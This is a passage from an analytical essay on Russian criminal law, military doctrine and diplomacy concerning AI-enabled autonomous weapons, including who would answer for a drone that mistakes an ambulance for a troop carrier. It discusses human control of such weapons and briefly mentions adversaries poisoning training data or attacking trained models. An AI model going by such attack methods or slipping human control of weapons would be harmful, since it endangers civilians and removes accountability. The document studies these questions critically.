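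Other Russian work supports his description of the law. *Public Administration and the Regulatory Space in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that Russia had strategies and standards for AI but no real legal regulation. *Theoretical and Legal Aspects of Criminal Law Protection of Military Robotics* (2026) found that the Criminal Code still had no offences specific to military robotics, though the paper dealt with crimes against military robots, not harm done by them.

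Still, Glukhov's conclusion goes too far. Criminal law does not normally need a separate rule for each tool. Someone who deliberately runs a person over with a self-driving car commits murder, even if the law on murder does not mention such cars.

In war, Article 356 of the Criminal Code, reproduced in English in the University of Nottingham's *Intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population*, punishes cruel treatment of prisoners and civilians and the use of means and methods of warfare that Russia's treaties ban. Lisauskaite (2025), in *Prohibited Methods of Warfare*, explains that the article does not list the banned methods, so a court has to look for them in the treaties. She also cites the Defence Ministry's 2001 manual on international humanitarian law, which lists banned methods such as killing civilians and shelling hospitals that are not in military use. Mironenko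 (2024), in *Criminal Law Characteristics of the Forms of Use of Prohibited Means and Methods of Warfare*, includes indiscriminate attacks that endanger civilians among the acts the article covers. An officer who sent a drone to kill civilians would therefore break existing rules, whatever software the drone used.

Glukhov's argument is much stronger for mistakes. An officer accused of carelessness can fairly ask what a careful officer would have done. The public rules give him little guidance on whether he may launch if the software is right nine times out of ten, or whether he must first find out if there are ambulances in the area. Article 349 of the code punishes soldiers who cause serious harm by breaking the rules for handling weapons, but it is of little use if nobody has written such rules for AI weapons. Secret rules may exist, and Glukhov complained particularly about the lack of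 public ones.

The ministry could not create a new crime by issuing an order or a concept, because Article 1 of Russia's Criminal Code requires any new law on criminal liability to become part of the code. But clear ministry rules would give courts a standard for judging carelessness under the existing articles.

### What Glukhov wanted the law to settle

Glukhov called for work to begin on a concept for the military use of AI. He wanted it to settle these points:

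1. In which areas of military activity AI is acceptable, including whether it may handle personal data and state secrets, and which significant decisions a person must make.
2. Which types of weapons must not have AI, because only a person may pull the trigger.
3. The rights, duties and responsibilities of officials who use AI, so that they do not commit war crimes with it.
4. When AI may act without an operator's approval. His example was destroying a missile or drone on its way to a command post. He thought that AI decisions in offensive operations and with cyber weapons also needed clarification.
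5. How to divide authority and responsibility when AI prepares a decision for a person to approve, and when the operator may reject it without legal consequences for himself.
6. How to supervise AI systems and provide objective information about them to their owners or regulators.
7. When an AI system must break off an attack, for example because the enemy has raised a white flag, or because the target is wounded or turns out to be a non-combatant.
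8. Who may own and use military AI, so that terrorists and criminals do not get hold of it.
9. How to divide liability to third parties among the state, the military command and the manufacturer. This includes liability for cyber attacks and for technical failures that the operator did nothing to cause. He thought the law on compulsory insurance might also have to change.
10. Who is responsible for a system that can teach itself.

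The right to reject the machine's advice is perhaps the most practical of these ideas. Operators have a reason to agree with the software, because they can blame it if they follow its advice and hit an ambulance, but must justify themselves to their commander if they overrule it and let a real troop carrier escape. Glukhov did not want an operator to be like "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon", pressing whatever button the AI recommends.

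Glukhov's list of decisions reserved for people would give legal force to Osadchuk's "never", something Russia has not publicly done. Glukhov also wrote that new military technology should not develop in a legal vacuum and noted the lack of international treaties on it, but Russian diplomats say existing law is enough.

### The responsibility gap

Glukhov was mainly worried about missing rules. Many philosophers and lawyers think the problem would remain even with good rules, and they call it the responsibility gap. Evseev (2025), an associate professor at the Russian State University of Justice, calls it a "lacuna of impunity" in *"Beautiful Future"?*, an article on AI and international crimes. The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

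1. When a weapon does serious wrongful harm, somebody should be punishable for it.
2. It is fair to punish people only if they intended the harm, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
3. An autonomous weapon can do serious harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen.
4. Punishing the machine makes no sense.
5. So some serious harm will leave nobody whom a court could fairly punish.

The least controversial premise is that machines are not themselves responsible for harm. Evseev rejects as premature the idea of treating the weapon as an "electronic person" with its own liability. He cites Valery Zorkin, chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, who argued that AI has no guilty mind and no property from which to pay damages.

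The demand that somebody be punishable for harm done by an AI weapon is open to question, because terrible harm already goes unpunished in ordinary wars. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. According to Evseev, the strike killed 91 civilians, although the colonel had a subordinate ask an informant at least seven times whether any civilians were nearby. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were there. People made all the decisions in that attack, so gaps in responsibility are not unique to AI. They could widen, though, if armies adopt weapons whose mistakes are harder to foresee.

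Whether a mistake is unforeseeable depends on how precisely somebody has to foresee it. An officer cannot know that his drone will hit a particular ambulance, but he can know that the software sometimes mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, since testers can measure how often it does. If it makes that mistake with one ambulance in fifty, he can hardly call it unforeseeable when it happens. Honest testing would therefore close much of the responsibility gap, provided the results reach the officers who give the orders. Russia's requirement of adequate knowledge helps if it obliges the official to find out the results, but without that obligation he is less likely to be held responsible if he doesn't ask.

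Some mistakes will remain unforeseeable. For example, an army might cover its ambulances with a new kind of netting that was not in any test, and the software might react to it in a way that surprises even its developers. The official rule still makes the officer who gave the order responsible. But Article 5 of the Criminal Code forbids criminal liability for harm caused without guilt, and under Article 28 a person is not guilty if he could not have foreseen the harm. The officer would therefore have to account for the attack, but a court would have nobody to punish.

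Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon's program can learn. Glukhov argued that once a program has changed itself, its developer cannot be responsible for what it does, and its operator cannot fully control a system whose rules of behaviour he does not know. Zorkin took nearly the opposite view, that a machine can do only what people put into it, so its mistakes are its creator's. Zorkin's view is too simple for a program that retrains itself on pictures its creators never saw.

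But Glukhov overlooked the person who let the weapon keep learning after its tests. Suppose a unit's drones retrain every night on the day's video, and become better at finding troop carriers but worse at recognising ambulances. Whoever authorised the retraining without new tests took an obvious risk, even if he could not predict this mistake. The official rule covers him, if at all, only through its general words about decisions to develop and use weapons. The officer who orders the mission may know only last week's version of the software. A rule that the software must stay fixed after testing, or be retested after every change, would do more to close this gap in responsibility than naming an official does.

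Russia also relies on command responsibility, according to Mako's commentary for the Lieber Institute. Williamson (2008), a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in *Some Considerations on Command Responsibility and Criminal Liability* that under this doctrine commanders must train their subordinates in IHL and take measures to prevent and punish violations, and can become criminally liable if they do not. The doctrine is difficult to apply to drones because they are not subordinates.

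According to Evseev, the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend holds that weapons are not "forces" under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, to which Russia is not a party. Weigend suggested adding a rule that a commander is liable if he could foresee that the weapon was about to do serious harm to protected people or objects. Evseev doubted that commanders without technical training could foresee what even developers sometimes cannot. The clearest case for liability would be a commander who saw the weapon stray off course in trials and used it in combat anyway.

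Evseev concluded that people must keep "meaningful human control", a concept that Russian diplomats reject. He warned that without it, commanders will blame the machine. He accepted that Russia may take any position it likes on these weapons, as long as it does not encourage impunity by blocking every attempt at international control.

### An ambulance mistaken for a troop carrier

Suppose a major orders a drone unit to attack armoured vehicles on a six-kilometre stretch of road behind the enemy's lines. A sergeant enters the mission and launches the drone. Its recognition software, which a private company developed and the ministry accepted, misidentifies a tracked ambulance as a troop carrier. The drone strikes the ambulance, killing two medics and three wounded soldiers. Mud had covered the red cross, and neither the major nor the sergeant knew an ambulance was there. The mistake is plausible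 because some vehicles, such as the Soviet-designed MT-LB, serve in both roles.

| | Official rule | Russian law as it stands | Glukhov's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Responsible, because he assigned the mission and ordered it | No war crime without intent; possibly an offence of carelessness | Probably no offence, because no rule told him when to trust the software |
| Sergeant | Not singled out | Not liable if he carried out a binding order that he did not know to be illegal | His duties, and his right to overrule the software, still need defining |
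| Developer | Responsible for the decision to develop the weapon | The company cannot commit a crime; an engineer could, if he broke a duty | New law should set the developer's share; doubtful if the software has taught itself |
| State | Responsible under international law | Not a criminal defendant; compensation uncertain | New law should set the state's share |

The major's order was lawful as far as he knew, because armoured vehicles are military targets. Attacks on medical vehicles can be war crimes, and the ICRC's *Definition of War Crimes* treats serious violations of IHL as war crimes in every kind of armed conflict. But the major did not intend to hit an ambulance. Under Article 24 of the Russian code, carelessness alone is a crime only where the relevant article says so, and Article 356 does not mention it.

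A prosecutor would have to turn to the articles on negligence. Under Article 109 of Russia's Criminal Code, causing death by negligence carries up to two years in prison, or up to three if the person performed his professional duties improperly. Causing more than one death is a separate, more serious charge. Russian prosecutors are unlikely to apply an ordinary homicide article to an attack on an enemy ambulance. Even if they did, they would have to show what the major should have checked, and Glukhov's missing rules would matter for that.

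If the major had read a test report about muddy ambulances and had known of an aid station at the end of the road, he could have foreseen the deaths. If he did foresee them and did not care, Russian law would treat this as a form of intent, and prosecutors could then argue for a charge under Article 356. The official rule makes him responsible whether or not he had this information.

The main provision for the sergeant is Article 42, on carrying out orders. In the English text in the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order*, a person who causes harm while carrying out a binding order commits no crime, and whoever gave the "illegal order" is criminally responsible. Someone who intentionally commits a crime on an order he knows to be illegal is liable in the usual way. In *Execution of an Order in the Commission of War Crimes*, Kotov and Troitsky (2021) consider it especially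 difficult to establish that the person understood the order to be illegal.

The article was not designed for a case like this. It excuses the sergeant, but it does not make the major liable, because his order was not illegal. The major is not liable under command responsibility either, because the sergeant committed no crime that the major should have prevented. If the sergeant had seen a red cross on his screen and had time to call the drone off, he could not rely on the order, because the major had not ordered him to attack ambulances.

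It is harder to say who the developer is. Russia's rule covers manufacturers, but only individuals can commit crimes under Russian law, so an investigator would have to find a particular engineer or manager. Evseev points out that several companies, often in different countries, may have contributed to the software. If the engineers trained it on 12,000 pictures of troop carriers and 40 of ambulances, that might be bad work, but it would not obviously be a crime unless they broke a safety standard or hid failed tests from the ministry.

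In its 2026 paper, Russia called a proposal for international help in making private companies comply with international law "counterproductive" and said each state should regulate this itself. A Russian developer's responsibility would therefore depend in practice on the Russian legislation that Glukhov considered inadequate.

The state's responsibility is the strongest part of the official rule. Under international humanitarian law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it, even if nobody proves that a particular officer was guilty. If the ministry never tested the software on ambulances, the army may have failed to take proper precautions even though every individual acted in good faith. But if the tests were thorough and the mistake was reasonable, there may have been no violation.

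Enforcement is a separate problem. The medics' families could not take a new case to the European Court of Human Rights, which in September 2022 lost jurisdiction over anything Russia did from then on. In Russian civil law, the owner of a "source of increased danger" generally pays for the harm it does even without fault. Glukhov noted that a 2021 amendment to Russia's weapons law put weapons in this category, but that the law covers only a small part of the armed forces' weapons. *Questions of Legal Liability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Combat Operations* (2024) examines how to compensate non-combatants harmed by a robot acting without human involvement, and proposes new legislation. Such a law might still not help the medics' families if it treated medics and wounded soldiers as members of the enemy's forces.

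## How Russian officers argue for both autonomy and human decision

Glukhov feared that a court might find nobody to punish when an AI weapon kills the wrong people, but he did not want Russia to do without such weapons. At the end of his article, which CNA translated, he predicted that the state that wins the race to create AI will gain a critical military advantage. Other Russian authors take a similar position. Buravlev and Vetoshkin deny in an article that AI can replace human intellect, but Puranen and Kukkola cite the same article for the view that Russia needs military AI because falling behind would threaten its security and sovereignty.

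Capable machines and human decisions are compatible, but they are hard to combine because autonomy is most useful when nobody has time to decide or when no signal can reach the weapon. Russian authors deal with this in four ways. Some let AI advise while the commander decides, and some have a person set the goal and leave the steps to the machine. Others would allow full autonomy only for certain tasks, such as air defence, and still others expect it only at a later date.

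### The case for autonomy

In his 2022 article, Glukhov argued that as fighting gets faster, commanders have to automate as much as they can, because the human brain processes information more slowly than a computer and any delay in a decision can lead to defeat. One of his examples was ATLAS, an American programme for a virtual assistant to tank crews. According to its technical documentation, ATLAS would detect, identify and hit targets at least three times faster than people.

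This is a good argument for automating the work before a decision, but not always for removing the human decision. Suppose a crew needs 15 seconds to find a target and aim, and three more to confirm that the target is legitimate. A machine that finds and aims three times faster cuts the total from 18 seconds to eight. Removing the confirmation as well saves only three more. The person becomes the main source of delay only when the machine's share of the work is very short and a few seconds matter, for example when a missile is about to hit the ship.

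Some officers have estimated how much they expect AI to help. Puranen and Kukkola cite Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, then head of the General Staff's academy, and a 2023 article on strike aircraft for the claim that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. According to Glukhov, American experts expected a much smaller gain, with AI making units 2 to 2.5 times more capable. The five-to-fifteen range is so wide that it looks like a guess about future weapons rather than a measurement of existing ones.

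Jamming is a stronger argument for weapons that work unsupervised, because even a well-trained operator cannot command a drone that receives no signal. In *Prospects for the application of robotic complexes (systems) with artificial intelligence*, Breshenkov and Nechayev (2025) want military robots to become more autonomous, partly so that they can withstand electronic attacks on their links. Both work at the research centre of the National Guard, an internal security force that is outside the Defence Ministry and also fights in Ukraine. Their paper appeared in the Guard's own journal, which does not give their ranks.

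Russian air defence officers know how vulnerable these links are because they plan to attack them. An article on counter-drone systems in the same CNA collection describes a barrier in which jammers first suppress enemy drones' control and navigation channels, and anti-aircraft units then shoot at any drones the jamming has not stopped. Officers who plan such a defence have to expect the enemy to jam Russian drones too. Still, a lost link is a better reason to automate navigation than to automate the choice of target.

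Breshenkov and Nechayev also expect robots to reduce losses, the number of troops a task requires, and the physical and psychological strain on those troops. This is the least controversial of the arguments, and naval officers also make it. Puranen and Kukkola cite Admiral Nikolai Evmenov, among others, on the uses of military robots. Evmenov commanded the navy when his article appeared in *Voennaya Mysl* in December 2023.

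However, keeping soldiers off the battlefield to save their lives does not require taking the decision to fire away from them. Glukhov described a 2021 exercise in which operators 1.5 kilometres away chose the targets and controlled Uran-9 and Nerekhta ground robots in real time, and the robots hit those targets. Autonomy would help only because operators at that distance are still within range of enemy weapons, and because each robot needs at least one operator.

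The shortage of operators matters most for swarms. *Robotisation of the Battlefield*, a March 2026 presentation posted by the Russian think tank CSR North-West, predicts that the reach of operations will grow exponentially once forces overcome the barrier of "objects per operator". The claim appears on a slide without a developed argument, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each drone needs a ten-second decision every two minutes, an operator who does nothing else can handle at most 12. In a swarm of 60, software would have to make four out of five decisions.

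In *The Intelligence of the Future Ground-Based Robotic Complexes Combat Properties*, Abrosimov and Gladky (2024), researchers at a Defence Ministry centre, envisage robots that exchange information over a network and control one another without an operator. *Robotization of the battlefield and its possible impact* goes further, forecasting that networked "partner robots" would give each weapon so much support that armies might no longer need to form tactical groups from different branches of the forces.

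### The case for keeping people in charge

Burenok, the reserve major general who complained that people call almost any programmed object AI, is also one of the more worried Russian authors. His *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (2021) listed eight unsolved problems. It grew out of a talk at the Army-2021 forum and appeared in the journal of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, which he heads.

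One problem he raised is recognition. He asked what signs an AI system would use to tell fighters from non-combatants in the same place, and how to stop it from attacking medics, the wounded, people who are surrendering or survivors of a shipwreck. These questions are hard because a wounded soldier, for example, wears the same uniform as a healthy one, so the answer often depends on behaviour rather than appearance.

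Burenok's evidence is weaker than his questions. He wrote that existing robotic systems do not yet comply with the legal limits on attacks, and he cited American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. But people piloted those drones and approved the strikes, so the deaths count against trusting human decisions as much as against trusting AI. His two figures are also hard to reconcile. One is that 317 strikes in Pakistan killed at least 67 civilians, and the other is that strikes in Pakistan and Yemen killed 28 civilians for every terrorist.

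Enemy deception is another reason for caution. Burenok worried that hackers would insert malicious programs into AI systems. Zatsarinny and Ivanov, who work at a civilian institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, added in *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* (2025) that an enemy can manipulate a system's training data or attack the trained model. They also pointed out that most AI development in Russia still relies on foreign software and hardware, which makes it hard to build systems that the armed forces can trust.

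Keeping a person in the loop does not completely solve this problem, since an enemy can deceive people too. Glukhov himself described software that imitates a commander's voice and gives false orders over the radio. A soldier who obeys such an order is no more reliable than a hacked computer. But if the person has some source of information other than the machine, an enemy trying to fool both usually has to deceive them in different ways.

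Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov and two co-authors made a more general point in a June 2022 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, also translated by CNA. They wrote that the more complex a command system is, the more vulnerable elements it has. They were thinking of an enemy with advanced technology, but the same would be true of a Russian system.

Electronic attack, such as jamming, makes autonomy attractive but might also make an autonomous machine dangerous. Burenok feared that electronic warfare, electromagnetic radiation or the shock of explosions might upset a "strong" AI, one close to the human mind, much as stress can drive a person mad. He admitted that strong AI did not exist, but present weapons have a simpler version of the problem, because interference with a sensor can make ordinary recognition software misidentify objects.

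Zatsarinny and Ivanov put opaque reasoning first on their list. They wrote that nobody can fully explain a neural network's results, because these depend on the network's structure, the training data, any later training and many other factors. They concluded that Russia needs to rewrite its standards, certification procedures and safety assessments as AI enters military equipment. In practice, an officer cannot find out why the software produced a result and judge whether the reasons are good.

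*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) describes a further objection from Defence Ministry researchers. They argue that a neural network learns from a sample limited by what experts know and what official manuals contain, so it would miss the ingenious and risky solutions that people find under stress. A human commander draws on a lifetime's experience, which "does not fit into any computer program in principle". Bendett is an analyst at CNA, the American research organisation that translated Glukhov.

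This objection applies more to command than to weapons, since a drone looking for a tank needs little ingenuity. It is also too broad, because a program that learns by fighting thousands of simulated battles can find moves that are in no manual, though they may work only in the simulator. Glukhov gave the example of ALPHA, an American program that beat an experienced pilot in virtual air combat in 2016.

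The legal reasons are mostly those given in the previous section, but Burenok doubted that the official rule is right to hold the commander who gave the order responsible for a crime that AI decides on. He argued that the commander cannot control the system, especially if it is a strong one.

Russian military regulations also give the commander sole authority, *edinonachalie*, which means that he has full power to give orders to his subordinates and answers personally to the state for his unit. A machine that chose its own targets would fit badly into this system, because it would make decisions in his unit but he could not question or discipline it as he could a subordinate. According to Bendett, ministry officials say that the human commander always makes the final decision.

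But sole authority protects the commander's position more than it protects people near the target. A commander who orders the launch of an autonomous drone has fully exercised his authority, even if nobody then looks at what the drone attacks.

For his last problem, Burenok asked why soldiers would keep improving their knowledge and skills if AI does most of the work. This matters for human control because a supervisor has to be better at the job than the machine in at least some cases. An operator who has not identified a vehicle himself for two years is unlikely to notice when the software misidentifies one.

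### AI advises and the commander decides

Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian authors usually give AI a supporting role in command systems and do not endorse merging human and machine thinking. Chinese authors, by contrast, expect people and AI to form a "hybrid intelligence". One Russian text they cite, by Kozichev, Sukhorutchenko and Kargin (2022), describes a "Unified Information Space", a shared store of data in which AI would give commanders more reliable information in closer to real time. Colonel General Trushin similarly describes AI as an operator's assistant.

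The person still chooses between options, or can at least refuse. How much this matters depends on the time available. Suppose software locates an enemy howitzer five seconds after it fires and recommends a strike, and the howitzer's crew will need three minutes to drive away. An officer can spend two of those minutes looking at the drone picture and checking for houses nearby. Although the software is far faster than he is, he only has to act before the crew leaves, so he has time to make a real decision.

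If the target is a group of attack boats 40 seconds from the harbour, the operator can do little except accept the software's choice. Bendett doubts whether operators will be able to make the correct final decision as combat speeds up. Glukhov wanted operators to have the right to overrule the software, which would protect them from their superiors but would not give them more time.

Bendett also describes a later stage in Russian military thought, in which people mainly monitor the battlefield, analyse the decisions that robots have made and oversee the issuing of attack commands. The person would then be on the loop rather than in it. This change requires only that the supervisor no longer have time to reject the AI's decisions, so officials could still call the AI an assistant after it had stopped advising.

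### A person sets the goal and the machine chooses the steps

Glukhov describes military robots with AI whose operators set only the final goal, which fits this arrangement. Abrosimov and Gladky quote a similar definition from a Russian standard for mobile robots, under which a robot in autonomous mode receives a task from an operator or an external control system and completes it without further interaction with either. They find such definitions too simple, because a combat robot must also interpret its task correctly and cope with surroundings not prepared for it.

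This arrangement is among the least sensitive to speed of the four. The person decides before the mission, so how quickly the machine later picks a target doesn't affect his decision. His decision loses value mainly when the situation changes afterward, as with the crews who surrendered while a munition was out of contact.

How much the robot decides also depends on how precise its goal is. An officer who orders it to destroy two howitzers at the edge of a wood leaves it little to decide. If he orders it to stop the enemy from shelling a bridge, it could attack the howitzers, a lorry bringing their ammunition or an observer in a church tower. Whether to fire at the church is a legal and moral judgement, and under the second order the robot would make that judgement as one of the "steps".

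Abrosimov and Gladky make the division even less clear. They list ten kinds of robot autonomy, the first of which is autonomy in setting and changing goals. They do not explain how far a robot may depart from the task its operator gave it. If it can replace "hold the crossroads" with "clear the farm from which the enemy threatens the crossroads", the operator has not really set the goal of attacking the farm. According to Bendett, ministry researchers regard setting goals as a human prerogative today but think more human functions could pass to AI.

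Abrosimov and Gladky still give a person a role during the mission. A robot might have one system for telling friend from foe and another for destroying itself, with a person making the final decision. They regret that designers have so far developed such systems only as concepts, if at all. The idea also conflicts with the standard's definition of autonomous mode, since a person cannot confirm whether the soldiers ahead are Russian if the robot completes its task without further contact.

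### Full autonomy for some tasks only

Glukhov's example of a task for AI alone was shooting down a missile or drone on its way to a command post. A person decides where to put the system, when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. After that, the person either takes no part or watches, ready to switch it off.

This arrangement still works despite the difference in speed because it is designed for that case. It is also the easiest to defend morally, because there is no time to ask anyone and an incoming missile or drone has nobody aboard. The crew can also learn beforehand what normally flies over the post, and a mistake usually destroys only a machine. The moral case is weaker if the system may also fire at crewed aircraft, since it could then shoot down an airliner or a friendly helicopter.

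The argument's weak point is the word "defence", because a robot defending itself during an offensive is also attacking people. Abrosimov and Gladky imagine a ground robot that identifies a threat and then works out a response, which may be to destroy the source of the threat, avoid it or ask other machines for help. If the robot is advancing into a village, destroying the source means shooting at whoever fired. That may be an enemy soldier, a frightened resident or a Russian unit that has mistaken the robot for an enemy one.

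Limiting what the machine may shoot at would work better than limiting why it may shoot. Engineers can test a rule such as "only missiles and drones", but a rule that allows only defensive use is harder to test because almost any army describes much of what it does as defence. Glukhov did not settle where the boundary should run or name the weapons that he thought should have no AI at all.

### Full autonomy later

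Other authors avoid the conflict by treating fully autonomous weapons as a future development. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russian military scholars expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop. Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2021 article by Galkin and Stepanov in *Voennaya Mysl* and a 2023 article by Durnev, Guseva and Kladukhin. If the estimate is counted from those years, the robots would arrive between 2031 and 2038.

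The year 2035 also comes up, but on thin evidence. Glukhov cited media reports that the Russian military would move by then to creating fully autonomous drones and groups of military systems. Breshenkov and Nechayev wrote that fully autonomous robots could be widely used by 2035, relying on a 2016 paper. That paper is older than the war in Ukraine and the neural network designs behind most of today's AI, so it is weak evidence for the date.

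Abrosimov and Gladky doubt that anyone will build a fully autonomous, multi-purpose robot even in the long term. They think it would cost far too much. Several parts it would need, such as a store of rules for unusual situations and algorithms for independent decisions, existed only as verbal descriptions when they wrote.

They may be right about the robot infantryman, but most of the weapons in dispute are much simpler. A munition that searches a field for vehicles and dives on one needs only a camera, recognition software and an instruction, not rules for every unusual situation. It can attack without a person long before anyone builds a robot that could replace an infantryman, so a forecast about such robots is no reason to delay deciding what the munition may do.

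Postponing autonomy leaves all decisions to people until the planned date, but does not guarantee them a role afterwards. It also does not address the need for speed. If people stay in charge only because machines are not yet good enough, that reason will disappear when the machines improve. Burenok's legal concerns would remain, because even a perfect recognition system could not stand trial.

### Who would do without a human decision

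Breshenkov and Nechayev come closest to openly welcoming weapons with no human in the loop. They write that autonomous weapon-control systems on robots will be able to choose and destroy targets by themselves with high accuracy, and list these systems among the technical solutions that will help the Guard do its job. Drawing on the 2016 paper, they also write that the final aim of robotisation is to exclude human participation completely.

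In the officers' view, present rules do not allow robots to decide by themselves to strike, but practice in Ukraine already goes well beyond those rules. They want legislation to name the people who answer for the results, and its drafters to treat greater autonomy as important in principle. To support the claim about Ukraine, they cite an article in an army magazine and an earlier review by Breshenkov, but describe no particular attack. They also say that giving AI more power to decide on the use of weapons is "international practice", but offer no example.

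In their article, they write of robots using weapons against an enemy or a "violator", but they give the second category too little attention. The Guard polices mass events, fights organised crime and protects important sites, and a person who climbs the fence of such a site is not a combatant. Outside armed conflict, the law generally allows officers to kill only as a last resort to protect life. A machine would have to judge whether the intruder threatened anyone, which is much harder than recognising a tank.

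Some others expect machines to take over the fighting or the decisions. Bendett quotes a deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, roughly Russia's counterpart to DARPA, the American military research agency, who said in 2020 that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. He also mentions Russian experts who think their military intends to move fully from human to machine decisions. These are predictions, and the people making them do not necessarily recommend such weapons.

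Puranen and Kukkola conducted the broadest survey of the debate. They collected Russian articles published between 1 January 2014 and 14 October 2024 from East View, a commercial database of military and security periodicals, and added articles from leading foreign-policy journals. They used leaders' statements, strategy documents, laws and news reports as background. They grouped the passages about AI by theme and condensed the themes into seven "core assumptions". Five concern subjects such as information superiority, deterrence and Russia's sovereignty, so the human role in attacks is a small part of the Russian discussion.

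One core assumption in Russian military writing is that robots will fill the battlefield and that the most advanced will be fully autonomous, choosing targets and acting on them independently or in swarms. But Puranen and Kukkola also found that Russian writers have pointed to ethical and legal risks since the early 2020s and usually reject "terminator" robots. They don't say how many writers hold each view. Open approval like Breshenkov and Nechayev's seems uncommon, since Burenok, Glukhov and the two ministry researchers all attach conditions, but a handful of articles is too few to establish a proportion.

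Bendett reads the ministry's position as more cautious than the forecasts. He says that keeping a human in the loop is the guiding approach to its research and development, and that the document Russia released in March 2023 enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI. This is compatible with Puranen and Kukkola's findings, which concern what authors expect later rather than how the ministry presents its current work. However, Bendett's evidence is mainly public statements, and human control over "many aspects" of military AI does not necessarily mean human control over every attack.

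Neither kind of sample can show what the ministry has ordered. Bendett thinks officers probably continue some of these arguments in classified settings, where they can discuss actual weapons. Journals also overrepresent people who like to write about new technology. Some of them work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. For example, Durnev co-wrote one of the two articles behind the estimate of 10 to 15 years. He also presented Abrosimov and Gladky's article to the journal of the academy that Burenok heads.

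The debate has continued since the survey ended. *Robotization of the battlefield and its possible impact* cites two articles published in *Voennaya Mysl* in March 2025. One is about problems with AI in the weapons of the Aerospace Forces. The other, which Abrosimov co-wrote, covers AI weapons from setting their requirements to using them in battle, judging by its title.

Ideas in military journals are most likely to influence weapons through technical requirements. Abrosimov and Gladky explain that a new weapon's "combat properties", such as firepower and mobility, become numbers in the requirements that its makers have to meet. In 2024 the existing documents did not list autonomy among these properties, and Abrosimov and Gladky proposed adding it, along with adaptability and safety in combat use. If the ministry accepted, a company could have to prove that its robot works alone for a set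 time. The ministry does not publish whether the same requirements would make the robot wait for a person before it fires.

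## Russia's case against new international rules

An international rule could settle what the ministry's unpublished requirements may leave open, such as whether a robot must wait for a person before it fires. Russia opposes new rules of this kind. Its case, put together from its papers and speeches of 2025 and 2026, runs as follows:

1. International humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to every weapon, including weapons with AI.
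2. Legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I stop unlawful weapons before troops receive them.
3. AI can make fewer mistakes than human operators, so weapons that use it can spare civilians.
4. States have not agreed on what the key terms mean.
5. Standards of "responsible" use have no basis in law and favour the countries that wrote them.
6. So new bans or restrictions are premature.

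In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, Vorontsov (2025) said he saw "no convincing grounds" for additional restrictions.

### Whether existing law is enough

Hardly any government denies that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but the law is general. It requires a commander to take precautions but doesn't specify how long a munition may search for targets after its last contact with the commander. Austria argued in September 2026 that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript.

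In its June 2026 paper, Russia wrote that states need a unified and clear understanding of how existing law works in practice for military AI, and called this a "necessary precondition" for meeting their obligations. It wants states to reach that understanding by discussing the law they already have. This position is coherent, since an agreed interpretation could in principle serve the same purpose as a new rule. But Russia also wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, and states that choose differently would lack the unified understanding it calls for.

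States have also added a specific rule to general law before. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, although IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, in *No Agreement to Open Negotiations on Binding Rules for Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes the protocol as an example of a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon, and says it has 111 parties. Russia could answer that a blinding laser does one thing, while AI is a component of weapons that do many things. That is a good reason to draft a narrow ban, for instance on weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict, but it doesn't justify having no ban.

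Some supporters of a ban appeal to the Martens clause, which Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no treaty covers a case. Vorontsov replied that these principles cannot be an "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for new prohibitions. He is probably right that the clause does not by itself outlaw a whole class of weapons. But states can agree by treaty to ban a weapon simply because they find it abhorrent, even if no existing law obliges them to.

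### Article 36 as a filter

Russia considers it an advantage that Article 36 does not prescribe how states must review new weapons or require them to publish the results, because this allows a "flexible and effective approach" that suits each state's capabilities.

Reviewers can only apply existing law, though, so they cannot supply a standard it lacks. If two armies tested the same munition and found that it mistook one ambulance in 50 for a troop carrier, one army's lawyers could approve it while the other's rejected it. Both armies would have complied with Article 36, and neither would have to tell anyone what it found.

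Article 36 also binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, which include Russia and China but not the United States or India. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, but Article 36 gives Russia no legal basis to demand that it review its AI weapons.

Software updates make reviews harder. An army that changes a drone's recognition program every few weeks has to decide when a new version is different enough to need another review. France wants binding rules and the United States doesn't, but both told the CCW's preparatory committee in September 2026 that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had not settled how to review modified systems.

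Russia accepts the voluntary exchange of good practice. This would help if states disclosed their error rates and the thresholds they applied, but Russia has not disclosed its own.

In its 2026 paper, Russia also described the review as a check against "relevant international treaties". The article is broader and covers any rule of international law that applies to the state, including customary law. The paper is an unofficial translation and the phrase may only be loose, but a reviewer who took it literally would not check the weapon against customary law.

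### Whether AI spares civilians

Vorontsov said it was "already clear" that weapons with AI can reduce harm and be more accurate than human operators. In its 2026 paper, Russia added that AI improves commanders' understanding of the civilian surroundings and lowers the risk of human error. It gave no test results but cited the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI, which lists such benefits alongside the risks.

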